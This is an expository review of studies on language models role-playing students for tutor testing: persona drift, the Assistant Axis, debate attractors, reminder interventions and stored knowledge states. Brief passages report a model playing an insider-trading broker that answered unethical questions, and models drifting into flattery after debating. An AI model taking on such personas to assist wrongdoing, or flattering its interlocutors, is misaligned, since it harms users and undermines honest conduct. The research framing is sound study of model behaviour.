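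The comparison has limits. A Stroop list presents all its conflicts at once, in a picture, and requires an answer to each. In a tutoring session, conflicts arrive one message at a time, and many replies involve none. Leins and colleagues apply the finding to personas by reasoning that accumulated conversation also competes with the system prompt, but the Stroop experiment included no conversation or persona. Patel himself told Dolan that few tasks resemble the Stroop task in activating one response so strongly in advance. He also expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, and notes that models tend to solve the task perfectly when they write code for it.

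Some interference may depend on the model. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) recommend assessing each model separately and suggest that modern systems can substantially reduce this kind of error.

The nearest evidence for simulated students comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.3-chat broke a pupil's profile more often when the teacher's question followed a conversation. Interference would produce this result, but so would attention decay or imitation of earlier mistakes in the transcript.

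### The character a model returns to

Neither explanation so far covers what a model does once its persona weakens. In principle, it could start playing a different student or produce nonsense. Luz de Araujo and colleagues followed characters for a hundred rounds and found that they became more like the same model without a persona, so the model's default behaviour seems to matter.

That default is the helpful AI assistant that developers train a raw language model to be. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. Their method used activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes:

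1. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected up to 1,200 answers for each role.
2. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character.
3. They did the same for the model's answers as its ordinary self.
4. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the ordinary self.

The result is a direction in the space of activations, called the Assistant Axis. The researchers can place any later reply along it to see how close the model is to its default character. Moving the activations along the axis also changes the character a model adopts. When the researchers pushed them away from the assistant end, the models adopted other identities more readily. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over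 ten years' experience.

In Llama 3.3, the roles most like the default assistant included teacher and reviewer, and those least like it included procrastinator and fool. In Gemma 2, "disorganized" was among the traits furthest from the default. A model playing a muddled or distractible student therefore probably starts far from its default, and if it drifted back, it would come to resemble a tutor. Lu and colleagues didn't test simulated students, but such drift would fit an earlier study in which a simulated student who was supposed to ask for study advice began giving it.

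In one case study by Lu and colleagues, Qwen moved back towards its usual assistant behaviour during a conversation. A user's first message told it to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and its activations moved far from the assistant end. They stayed there while the user asked about the broker's background, but moved back when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these requests, the activations were in the assistant's normal range, and Qwen refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. It had answered the earlier unethical questions every time. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor". The case study covers a single conversation, and the persona was set in a user's message instead of the system prompt, where it might have held better.

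### Drifting away from the assistant and towards it

The main finding of the same study seems to point the other way. Lu and colleagues gave the models no persona and had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default assistant character in coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. So a model can drift out of the assistant character during a long conversation, as well as into it from an assigned persona such as a vampire or an insider trader.

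The two findings are compatible if the conversation determines a model's position on the axis. Lu and colleagues predicted each reply's position from the user's latest message alone. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position thus depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before. Technical questions and requests for limited tasks or practical advice kept it near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away.

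A model that starts as the assistant can hardly become more like one, so it drifts visibly only when messages push it away from that role. A model that starts as Mia, a student, can drift a long way towards the assistant. A tutor's messages mostly push it in that direction, because they set limited tasks ("What is ½ + ⅓?") or ask technical questions ("Why do we need a common denominator?"). This would also explain why the models tested by Luz de Araujo and colleagues drifted further from their fictional characters when users wanted help than when an interviewer asked about the characters' lives.

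If so, a tutor who asks Mia about her weekend might bring back some of her character, as questions about the broker's past did for him. None of these studies tested this with a model playing a student. Moving a model away from its assistant persona wouldn't necessarily make it play Mia, since it could also become another character, such as a ghost or a pirate. The evidence also comes from non-frontier models without reasoning, talking to simulated users.

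### Borrowing from the other speaker

Li and colleagues' chatbots lost their own instructions and also picked up their partners'. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied this kind of influence in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Some debates were between two copies of the same model, and others were between two different models.

The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and removed what was specific to the topic. When a model debated itself, its replies started out much like any other model's but moved into a region of their own during the debate. The researchers call these regions attractors, a term for states that a system tends to settle into. The models' replies still ended up in separate regions when the researchers did not assign sides, so the debating roles had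 not created the pattern.

When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. The influence was unequal. Ko and Geiping measure how far model *A* moves towards its partner *B* as

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

The points $s_A$ and $s_B$ are where each model ends up when it debates itself, and $m_{A|B}$ is where *A* ends up with *B* as its partner. A value of 0 means *A* has not moved towards *B*'s usual end point, and 1 means it has moved the whole distance. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. The models also moved a good deal in other directions, so movement towards the partner's end point explains only part of where they finished.

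The shifts were visible in the text, where models that debated Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, as Haiku often does, and models that debated some other partners used more flattery. Assigned opinions were also unreliable. On questionnaires filled in during the debate, GPT, Gemini and Qwen tended to soften towards neutral whichever side they had to defend, while Grok kept a strongly supportive position.

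No model was playing a learner in these debates. But a developer who tests an AI tutor on a simulated student also has two models talking to each other. If the student model is easily influenced, Mia could pick up the tutor's vocabulary or its habit of praising everything. She might then sound more articulate with one tutor than with another, and the developer could mistake this for better teaching. Running the same persona with several tutor models would show how much of her behaviour comes from the tutor.

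The model may also imitate its own earlier replies. Once Mia has written one long, confident answer, the transcript presents her as someone who writes such answers. Ko and Geiping's debates don't isolate this effect, because every reply follows both the model's own words and its partner's. Xu and colleagues' retests are consistent with self-imitation but don't establish it. A cleaner experiment would take one transcript, correct only the student's first lapse, and compare what the model writes next with and without the correction. A user's latest message largely determines a model's position on the Assistant Axis, which suggests that self-imitation has limits, although that message is itself a response to what the model wrote before.

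### Text that is gone and text that goes unused

A simpler cause is that the model may no longer receive the earlier text. Software may drop or shorten old messages to save money or to stay within the model's context window. If Mia says "What drawing?" after the message about her drawing has been cut, the model has no record of it. If the message is still in the context, the model has failed to use it. The tutor sees the same reply in both cases, but a developer can tell which one occurred by checking what the software sent to the model.

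The remedy depends on whether the earlier message is still in the model's context. A reminder to "stay consistent with what you said earlier" can't restore a deleted message. Repeating a message that is still there adds no information, though it may make the information easier to use.

Nothing was missing from the context in the hundred-round dialogues. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that models got worse at following instructions specific to their persona as the dialogue grew, whether the user was interviewing the character or asking for help. Their scores on IFBench, a general test of following instructions, went up and down without a clear trend, and most of the changes were not statistically significant. The models had therefore become worse at staying in character rather than at following instructions in general.

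The simulated students with ADHD also still had their personas in the context. Pan and colleagues don't report whether the messages that TutorUp's students "forgot" were still in the context, so either explanation could account for the failure that tutors complained about.

A persona can also disappear from the system prompt while traces of it remain in the transcript. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a naturally occurring failure of this kind in an AI agent. Developers train models to treat system instructions differently from other text, so a model may give less weight to a persona that remains only in the dialogue. GPT-4o's low scores in EduPersona after the persona instructions had gone are consistent with this. Software that automatically shortens long conversations should always keep the persona when it removes old messages.

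### Does the drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a limited level, although these explanations could suggest that a simulated student gets steadily worse throughout a conversation.

They compare a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation. At each turn, both models assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. The divergence *D* measures how much those probabilities differ, with 0 meaning that they are identical. The proposed equation for its change from one turn to the next is

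$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic change, which can depend on the current divergence. $\eta_t$ is bounded random variation, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder. If a large divergence tends to shrink and a small one to grow, *D* settles around an equilibrium where the average change is zero.

Dongre and colleagues tested this in two settings. In the first, a model had to rewrite a passage eight times as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while new requests pushed it to be chattier or add a personal anecdote. In the second, which is closer to student simulation, models played customers in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles shop orders and flight bookings. Each customer had a profile and a goal. Without reminders, the divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing in either setting.

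To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \hat{D}^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the equilibrium was about 20.4. All the slopes were negative, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force that pulls the model back toward equilibrium when it drifts.

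However, a negative slope is weak evidence for such a force. Suppose the divergence *D* at each turn is a constant *c* plus independent random noise, with no force acting on it. The change from one turn to the next is then *c* − *D* plus noise, so the fitted slope is −1 and the estimated equilibrium is *c*. Two of the three slopes without reminders were close to −1, at −0.96 and −1.05. A slow upward trend with large fluctuations would also give a negative slope, and the trend would be hard to detect in only eight turns.

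The reference model reads the same conversation as the test model, so if the conversation pulls both in the same direction, the divergence can stay level while both drift. As a partial check, a separate model rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply suited the customer's profile, goal and situation. These scores were stable or rose slightly, which counts against a hidden decline. But in one set of results they averaged only 2.7 to 2.9, so the customers' replies were steady but mediocre. Elsewhere the paper lists scores of 4.1 and 4.4 for two of the same models, so it is unclear how well the customers did.

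In the free conversations about ADHD, observers' ratings of high-intensity students were still falling after nine replies. This doesn't directly refute the claim, because the observers rated visible symptoms rather than divergence from a reference model, and the equation allows for a period of change before the equilibrium. The fall was also slowing, from 2.6 points to 1.4. If each later drop shrank by the same proportion, the ratings would level off at about 10.4. That figure is only an illustration, because three averages can't establish a curve. Ratings on a scale that ends at zero also have to stop falling eventually.

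The hundred-round dialogues are a harder test because the characters' fidelity kept declining over far more replies than in either of Dongre and colleagues' settings, though these dialogues too used different measures. To settle the question for simulated students, researchers would need to run much longer tutoring conversations and measure both the divergence and the visible behaviour at the same points.

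For a tutor, the level at which a student's behaviour settles matters as much as whether it settles. A high-intensity student whose rating stopped falling at 10.4 would be steady from then on, but she would seem less distractible than a moderate student does at the start.

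## Do reminders keep a simulated student in character?

When a simulated student starts to drift out of character, a developer can give the model the persona again. This requires no retraining, and it works with commercial models whose internals the developer can't change. Leins and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations and found that every one slowed the drift without stopping it.

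The students had ADHD personas of high or moderate intensity, much like those in the study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, and told a friend about their school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the students. DeepSeek also played the friend, who was supposed to ask short follow-up questions and keep to lectures, group work and homework. Each conversation contained 14 student replies. The researchers ran 25 conversations for every combination of model, intensity and condition, which gave 200 conversations for each of the five interventions and 200 with no intervention.

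After every second student reply, the same four models judged the latest stretch of conversation without seeing the persona, using 18 items from the same questionnaire as in the earlier study. The average of their totals is an observer rating between 0 and 54. Each conversation has seven of these ratings, which Leins and colleagues call checkpoints.

### Three messages and two schedules

Before some of the student's replies, the software added an extra message to the model's context. There were three kinds:

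- The **reminder** was always the same two sentences. It began "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt" and asked the student to continue in a way that reflected it.
- **Reinjection** repeated the entire persona after the words "As a reminder of your persona".
- The **behaviour-specific instruction** came from a separate model, the monitor, which wrote two to four new sentences each time about what the student should correct. If a symptom had faded, for example, the monitor had to tell the student to "express it naturally in the current situation".

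The software removed each message after one reply, and the friend never saw it. The original persona stayed in the system prompt throughout.

On the fixed schedule, the software sent a message after the second, fourth and sixth checkpoints, before the student's fifth, ninth and thirteenth replies. On the triggered schedule, it could send one after any checkpoint from the second to the sixth, but only if the student's rating had moved far enough from its first value. The threshold was 4.31 points for high-intensity students and 4.36 for moderate ones, based on how much first ratings varied among untreated students. Leins and colleagues tested reminders and reinjection on both schedules, but behaviour-specific instructions only on the triggered one.

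### From a rating to the next reply

This invented example follows the study's procedure. Leo is a high-intensity student. In his first two replies he keeps losing his thread, and the judges give him an average of 2.5 out of 3 for being easily distracted and 30 in total. By his seventh and eighth replies he is giving an orderly account of a group project. The judges now give him 0.75 for distraction and 22 in total. The drop of 8 points exceeds the threshold of 4.31, so the software calls the monitor.

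The monitor receives Leo's persona, the last four messages and a table with a row for each of the 18 items. The row for distraction lists a target of 2.5, a current value of 0.75 and the difference between them. The monitor writes: "You are telling your friend about the group project. Let something in the room pull you off the subject, then ask where you were."

With this instruction in its context, the model writes Leo's ninth reply, in which he breaks off to complain about a noise in the corridor. The software then deletes the instruction, so the model writes the tenth reply with only the persona and the transcript, which now includes Leo's complaint. The judges rate these two replies together, so a rating taken just after an instruction covers one reply written with it and one written without it.

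### How much the messages helped

| Message | Schedule | Average rating, first to last checkpoint | Later change per checkpoint | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 to 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Reminder | Fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Reminder | Triggered | 26.6 to 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Reinjection | Fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Reinjection | Triggered | 26.2 to 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
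| Behaviour-specific | Triggered | 26.6 to 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

The last column compares rates of decline after the second checkpoint, the last one before any message could have an effect. For behaviour-specific instructions, the calculation is

$$1 - \frac{0.32}{2.39} \approx 0.87$$

The 87% figure is the reduction in the rate of decline between the second and seventh checkpoints. Over those five intervals, the two rates correspond to losses of about 1.6 points with behaviour-specific instructions and 12 without them. The total losses were 7.7 and 19.9 points, and students had lost most of the remaining 6 and 8 points, respectively, before the first message arrived. Over the whole conversation, behaviour-specific instructions reduced the loss by about 61%, reinjection by about a third and reminders by about a fifth. Students with behaviour-specific instructions ended with 71% of their first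 rating, and untreated students ended with 28%.

A message before the second or third reply might have prevented some of the early loss, but the study didn't include one. It is also unclear how much of that loss was a change in character, because later replies may have offered fewer occasions to show symptoms. The same may have happened in the earlier ADHD study, where ratings stayed level when the questions were fixed.

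Reinjection slowed the decline slightly more than reminders did, by 0.28 points per checkpoint (p = 0.008). Leins and colleagues call this advantage tentative because it wasn't significant at either intensity alone. Reminders slowed the decline significantly only in high-intensity students. This might be because the personas for the two intensities differ only in words such as "frequently" and "sometimes", which a reminder doesn't repeat. However, the study didn't test directly whether reinjection and reminders work differently at different intensities.

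### The effect wears off between messages

On the fixed schedule, the ratings went up and down. With reinjection, they rose by an average of 0.8 points between checkpoints when a message came in that interval, and fell by 5.2 points when none did. With reminders, they fell by an average of 0.6 points when a message came and 4.8 points when none did. These averages exaggerate the contrast, because the intervals without a message include the steep drop at the start of the conversation.

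Comparing them with untreated students at each checkpoint avoids that problem. Students on fixed reinjection were rated significantly higher at the third, fifth and seventh checkpoints, each of which followed a message. The difference was not significant at the fourth and sixth. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have disappeared two replies after the one shaped by the message.

The schedule also makes the final ratings look better than they would in a longer conversation. The last fixed message came before the thirteenth reply, and the last rating covers the thirteenth and fourteenth replies. If a friend had kept talking, the portrayal of the character would probably have been weaker a few replies later.

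Leins and colleagues then tested five fixed messages instead of three, in 200 further conversations for each message type. At the sixth checkpoint, when only students on the five-message schedule had just received a message, those students scored 3.4 points higher with reminders and 4.6 points higher with reinjection. At the last checkpoint, when students on both schedules had just received one, the gaps were much smaller (12.2 against 10.9 with reminders, and 13.6 against 13.2 with reinjection). More frequent messages thus reduced the dips in scores between messages but did little to raise final scores. The comparison is only descriptive because the researchers ran the extra conversations separately.

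Part of the fading may occur because each message is deleted after one reply. If the messages stayed in the context, they would keep some influence but also pile up. The study doesn't include that version.

### Why measuring drift did not improve the timing

A triggered schedule is meant to intervene only when a simulated student slips out of character. Across reminders and reinjection, it slowed the decline by only 0.11 points per checkpoint more than a fixed schedule, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.29).

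The trigger went off too readily to test the idea fairly. Judging from the fitted rates, students had typically lost 5 to 8 points by the second checkpoint, and the threshold was a little over 4. Most conversations therefore qualified for a message at the first opportunity and often kept qualifying. The median conversation on the triggered schedule received five reminders or four reinjections, compared with three on the fixed schedule, so the trigger worked much like a denser fixed schedule. It did better than the fixed schedule at the fourth and sixth checkpoints, when students on the fixed schedule had gone longest without a message.

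Leins and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies only to the trigger they tested. They also point out that any trigger based on measured drift has to wait until the student has drifted, whereas a reminder on a fixed schedule can arrive earlier. A test with a stricter threshold and the same number of reminders on both schedules would show whether measuring drift can save effort. Until then, developers have little reason to build a system to measure drift just to decide when to repeat the persona.

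### Was it the specific advice that worked?

Behaviour-specific instructions worked better than the other messages at both intensities, even though students received fewer of them (a median of three), so the number of messages can't easily explain the difference. Students received fewer partly because the instructions worked, since a student who stays near the first rating doesn't trigger another message.

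A bigger difficulty is that the same 18 items guided the correction and scored the outcome. The monitor told the student to show the behaviours whose scores had dropped, and the judges then looked for those behaviours. The students may have stayed in character better, but higher ratings can't establish that. Leo's rating would rise if he mentioned a noise in the corridor whenever his distraction score fell, even if a teacher found the habit mechanical. Leins and colleagues didn't assess how natural the conversations were or whether the students turned into stereotypes. Scoring the same transcripts with a questionnaire that the monitor had never used would be a simple first check.

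The monitor's target was also the student's behaviour in its first two replies, not the persona. If a model had overplayed a moderate student at the start, the monitor would have helped it to keep overplaying. The result is therefore about stability, which Leins and colleagues explicitly distinguish from validity.

The instruction also differed from reinjection in that it drew on the recent conversation and on ratings of individual behaviours, its wording was new each time, and a second model wrote it. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. For instance, a monitor given the conversation but not the ratings might do just as well, and would cost much less to run.

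The students in the untreated group received no extra message, so the study can't show how much of the reminders' effect comes from their content. Evidence from coding assistants suggests that this matters. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined how models change after long programming sessions, when a model that normally denies having preferences may name a favourite programming language. They found that nearly all of the 23 models they tested returned to their usual manner after one short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and gave an example of the required output format. The exchange also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted. On four tests of strict output formats, it improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but so did a similar exchange that didn't mention the persona.

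An interruption, regardless of its content, may therefore help a model. But these models were returning to their default character, which is probably easier than staying out of it, as a model playing a student must. Interruption also can't explain the gap between reminders and behaviour-specific instructions, since both interrupt the conversation.

### No people rated the students

The four judges in Leins and colleagues' study were language models, and the same four models played the students. The judges agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.97 for their average, where 1 is perfect, but they may agree because they share biases that a person wouldn't have.

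In other kinds of role-play, human and model ratings can differ widely. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), three human raters each found at least 88% of the replies from simulated clients coherent, while GPT-4 judged only about 70% coherent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 300 samples of behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a reply was, but only 0.14 for how deferential it was, which is what a tutor would need to judge in a student who gives in too easily.

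Model judges agree better with people when they have something definite to look for. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), human annotators and a model agreed closely on how well replies embodied an assigned persona. They agreed poorly on whether the style stayed consistent across turns, but so did the annotators among themselves. Signs of ADHD are fairly concrete, so the ratings in Leins and colleagues' study may be closer to the persona ratings than to the style ratings. But their judges didn't see the persona and had to work from two replies at a time. People would need to rate at least a sample of the same short excerpts to show how large the improvement would seem to a tutor.

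### Goal reminders for simulated customers

Dongre and colleagues tested reminders earlier on their simulated customers. At the fourth and seventh turns, the software restated the customer's goal, a reminder that contains more than a pointer to the system prompt but less than a whole persona. The table shows the average divergence from GPT-4.1 and the judge's average score out of 5.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence from GPT-4.1, without and with reminders | Judge's score, without and with reminders |
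|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83, 5.39 (−7%) | 2.84, 3.30 (+16%) |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82, 6.38 (−6%) | 2.86, 3.38 (+18%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88, 6.07 (−12%) | 2.69, 3.42 (+27%) |

The judge found a larger improvement than the change in divergence would suggest. This could be because the judge is given the goal, and a customer who has just been reminded of it is likely to mention it. Elsewhere, the paper reports that divergence fell by up to 30% for the smaller Llama model, which doesn't match the averages in the table.

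Dongre and colleagues argue that reminders lower the level at which drift settles, but their estimates only partly support this. The estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. They also report that divergence dropped immediately after a reminder for most models and that drift sometimes resumed in later turns, which resembles the pattern in the ADHD conversations.

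Reminders helped in different ways in the two studies. Without them, the quality of the simulated customers' replies stayed about the same throughout, so there was little decline for reminders to prevent, but reminders made the replies better overall. The simulated students were losing their character, and reminders only slowed the loss. Leins and colleagues suggest that the type of conversation may explain the difference. A shop assistant keeps asking about the order, which brings up the customer's goal again, whereas the friend said nothing that restated the student's persona.

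### What a model has already done matters more

Both studies rely on judgements about behaviour, which are open to dispute. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) instead used instructions that a program can check, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. They wrote 28 of these instructions and placed them in a user's message rather than the system prompt. They tested four open models in conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns, counting each question and its answer as one turn.

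In one experiment, the researchers controlled the earlier replies. They took ordinary questions and answers and left the answers alone, or changed them so that all of them followed the instruction or all of them broke it. They also varied how often the instruction appeared. The table gives the share of final replies that complied after 50 turns, for Llama 3 70B:

| Earlier replies in the transcript | No instruction | Instruction once, at the start | Instruction in every turn |
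|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the instruction | 59% | 78% | 85% |
| Left unchanged | 35% | 49% | 61% |
| All break the instruction | 9% | 16% | 31% |

Repeating the instruction helped in every row, but the earlier replies in the transcript mattered more. A model shown only replies that happened to follow the instruction, and never the instruction itself, complied almost twice as often as a model given the instruction 50 times alongside replies that broke it. This is good evidence that models copy their own earlier replies, at least with simple rules. It would also help explain why reminders did so little for the simulated students, since every out-of-character reply stayed in the transcript after each reminder was gone.

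Robinette and colleagues then tested ways to recover from a single lapse. In a 25-turn conversation, for example, the first 19 replies followed the instruction and the twentieth broke it. During the next four turns, the software applied a remedy whenever it detected a reply that broke the instruction, and the last turn was the test. There were five remedies that change only the prompt or the transcript:

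- **Reinstructing** repeats the instruction in the user's next message.
- **Teaching** also explains what was wrong with the previous reply.
- **Rewriting** replaces the faulty reply in the transcript with a corrected one.
- **Combining** adds the explanation, a corrected version of the reply and the instruction to the next message.
- **Summarising** replaces the whole conversation with a summary, followed by the instruction.

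These are the average rates of compliance over the three conversation lengths:

| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 46% | 62% | 80% |
| Reinstructing | 63% | 78% | 65% | 84% |
| Teaching | 63% | 77% | 65% | 86% |
| Rewriting | 64% | 52% | 61% | 80% |
| Combining | 54% | 73% | 62% | 85% |
| Summarising | 61% | 79% | 60% | 79% |

Gemma 2 27B gained the most from the remedies because it had the most compliance to recover. Without a remedy, its compliance fell from 74% after 10 turns to 32% after 50. For the other models, the best remedy added 4 to 7 percentage points. The paper's headline improvement of 79% comes from a method that changes the model's attention, not from any of these remedies.

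Rewriting helped less than one might expect from the first experiment, but these transcripts contained only one planted lapse among many good replies, so there was little to repair. Summarising gave the best result for Gemma 2 27B but made both Llama models slightly worse.

Teaching was hardly better than reinstructing, which seems to conflict with the success of behaviour-specific instructions in simulated students. The results may differ because an instruction like "Answer in bullet points" already specifies the correction, so an explanation adds nothing. An ADHD persona, however, covers inattention, forgetfulness, restlessness, impulsiveness and more, and repeating all of it doesn't identify which behaviour is missing. If this is right, specific corrections are most useful for complicated personas. An experiment would have to vary the persona's complexity to confirm this.

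### Corrections during a tutoring session

None of these experiments involved a tutor teaching a student. In a lesson, a monitor that compared a student's later replies with its first two would treat learning as drift. If a patient tutor had drawn out Mia, for example, the monitor would prompt her to be shy again, unless its target allowed for the changes her designer intended.

A correction can also reveal what the student isn't supposed to know. Robinette and colleagues found that combining remedies made Gemma 7B worse at following instructions such as never mentioning a password, because the corrections repeated the forbidden word. In 10-turn conversations, compliance with the security and alignment instructions fell from 61% to 44%. Correcting Mia with "You used sixths, but you don't know about common denominators" would likewise put the right method into the context just before her next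 answer. Restating what she does would be safer, as in "You add the top numbers, then the bottom numbers." Nobody has tested either wording on a simulated student.

Behaviour-specific correction also takes time. In the version Leins and colleagues tested, four judges rate 18 items after every second reply before the monitor can write a correction, and the study doesn't report how long this takes. A developer who runs simulated students overnight to test an AI tutor could accept the delay more easily than a trainee waiting for an answer. Leins and colleagues recommend repeating the full persona on a fixed schedule as a simple starting point. With that method, the simulated students' ratings still fell to about half their initial level after 14 replies.

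## Does it help to store the student's knowledge and history outside the dialogue?

Even with reminders and corrections, the model has to infer from a growing transcript what Mia now understands. Earlier language models often failed to keep a consistent level of knowledge when they simulated a student's answers before and after a lesson, according to *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content* (2024).

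An alternative is to write down what the student understands. The software keeps a student state, a record separate from the dialogue of what the student knows, believes or feels. It updates the record after each tutor message, and the model then writes the reply with the record in its context. In the notation of Scarlatos and colleagues, with *k* for the state and *U* for the update, this becomes

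$$k_i = U(k_{i-1},\; s_{<i},\; t_{\le i},\; q), \qquad \hat{s}_i \sim \mathcal{M}_S(s \mid s_{<i},\; t_{\le i},\; q,\; P,\; k_i)$$

The update can be another call to a language model, a set of fixed rules, or both. The transcript usually stays in the context, so whatever makes a model break character in a long conversation can still affect the reply. But the model no longer has to write the student's reply and determine whether she has learned something at the same time.

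### From concept maps to Reflect-Respond

Simulated pupils with an explicit knowledge state existed before language models. In learning by teaching, some early ones displayed their knowledge as a map of concepts, and the real pupil taught them by editing the map. *Teach AI How to Code* (Jin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes this history and how much work such systems took to build. One later system needed more than a thousand lines of Java to cover simple equations.

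Jin and colleagues first tried a language model without a stored state. Fifteen Python novices taught binary search to GPT-4, which was prompted to play a student with particular difficulties. Two-thirds of the novices found its competence awkward, and one said, "He is so much smarter than me." The simulated student, AlgoBo, made twice as many statements showing that it understood the material as the novices did.

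The researchers then gave AlgoBo a knowledge state that described its misconceptions and what it didn't know. When a learner teaches something correctly, a series of prompts called Reflect-Respond has AlgoBo fix the misconception and write code based on what the learner taught it. In a technical evaluation on several algorithms, the researchers found they could set AlgoBo's level of knowledge, hold it steady and adapt it within a conversation.

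Their larger experiment, with 40 novices, doesn't show what the stored state added. The comparison system lacked two other features: a mode in which AlgoBo asks "why" and "how" questions, and a helper that comments on the teaching. Learners using the full system wrote a larger share of messages that developed new ideas (p = 0.03), but the researchers attribute this to AlgoBo's questions.

*TeachTune* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to motivation and feelings. It lets teachers test a tutoring chatbot on simulated students before real pupils use it. The teacher chooses what the student knows and sets four traits, including academic stress and belief in one's own ability, on a five-point scale. The model turns these settings into a written overview of the student and follows it when replying.

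Ten teachers chatted with nine of these students without seeing the settings, then guessed them. The median error was 5% for knowledge and 10% for traits, so what the students said reflected their settings. But with one guess per student, the study can't show whether a student changed between the start and end of the chat. In a separate study, 30 science teachers built chatbots, and those using TeachTune reported a lower workload and checked a wider range of students than those using simpler tools. This is evidence that the tool is useful, but it doesn't show that the simulated students are consistent.

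### One misconception over three tutor messages

*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) trains AI tutors on simulated students. The training needed students who would not drop a misconception at the first objection, a failure that Do and colleagues had measured. After each tutor message, the simulator calls a language model once to update the student state and again to write the reply. The second call can't change the state. The state lists each skill that the problem requires as "mastered", "unmastered" or "misconception", with the false belief written out for each misconception.

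The example below is invented, but the misconception and the rules for updating it come from AdaTutor. Nina believes that "twice as many" means "two more". The tutor tells her that Ben has 6 marbles and Leo has twice as many, and asks how many they have together. Nina says that Leo has 8, so they have 14 together.

| What the tutor does next | State for "twice as many" | Nina's reply |
|---|---|---|
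| Says 14 is wrong and asks her to try again | Misconception: "twice means two more" | "6 and 2 more is 8, and 6 plus 8 is 14. I still get 14." |
| Says that "twice as many" doesn't mean two more | Unmastered | "Then I don't know how to work out Leo's." |
| Explains that it means two equal groups, and shows that twice 4 is 2 × 4 | Mastered | "So Leo has 12, and together they have 18." |

Under AdaTutor's rules, praise and requests to try again do not change the student's state. Rejecting a belief without replacing it with a usable method can leave the student with no method, which is why Nina gets stuck after the second message. She masters the skill only when the tutor replaces her belief with a valid method. If the tutor had only told her that the answer was 18, she could have repeated it, but she would still have believed on the next problem that "twice" means "two more".

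### Does the student act on the record?

Ambati and colleagues tested the updates on 40 cases, each with one gap or misconception relevant to the problem. Feedback about the student's actual difficulty changed the state in all 40. Asking for another try, giving irrelevant information, addressing a different skill or revealing the answer never changed it.

The students tested by Do and colleagues seemed far less selective, but that study counted changed answers, while this test counts changes in a record that the tutor never sees. The update instructions also explicitly tell the model to leave the state unchanged in several of these situations, so the result mainly shows that the model can follow those instructions.

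A further test shows that the record affects what the student does. The researchers removed the original problem and dialogue, kept only the record, and gave the students 300 new problems that required the same skills. Accuracy was 5.0% with the record from before the feedback and 67.7% with the record from after relevant feedback. Nothing else carried over, so the difference must come from the record. Students can also do worse than their record implies. After relevant feedback, they still failed almost a third of the problems, although the record listed the skill as mastered in all but one of the 40 cases.

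Replies with more to get wrong fitted the record less well. The researchers had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, check 180 replies written during tutoring:

- When a reply reached a skill that the student lacked or misunderstood, it fitted the state 76.1% of the time.
- Only 61.1% of replies fitted the state in every respect.

So about four replies in ten departed from the record somewhere, in conversations with at most five tutor messages. In the earlier test, where each student portrayed a single difficulty, the first of these figures was 88.9%. Ambati and colleagues measured all these rates after screening out any misconception that the simulated student didn't follow. Human raters looked at 20 replies and reached a clear verdict on 31 cases in which a reply used an affected skill. They judged 21 of these cases consistent, although pairs of raters agreed on only 41.8% of their labels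 overall.

Storing the student's knowledge and history outside the dialogue doesn't remove the competence paradox, because the second call still goes to a model that can solve the problem and has instructions not to.

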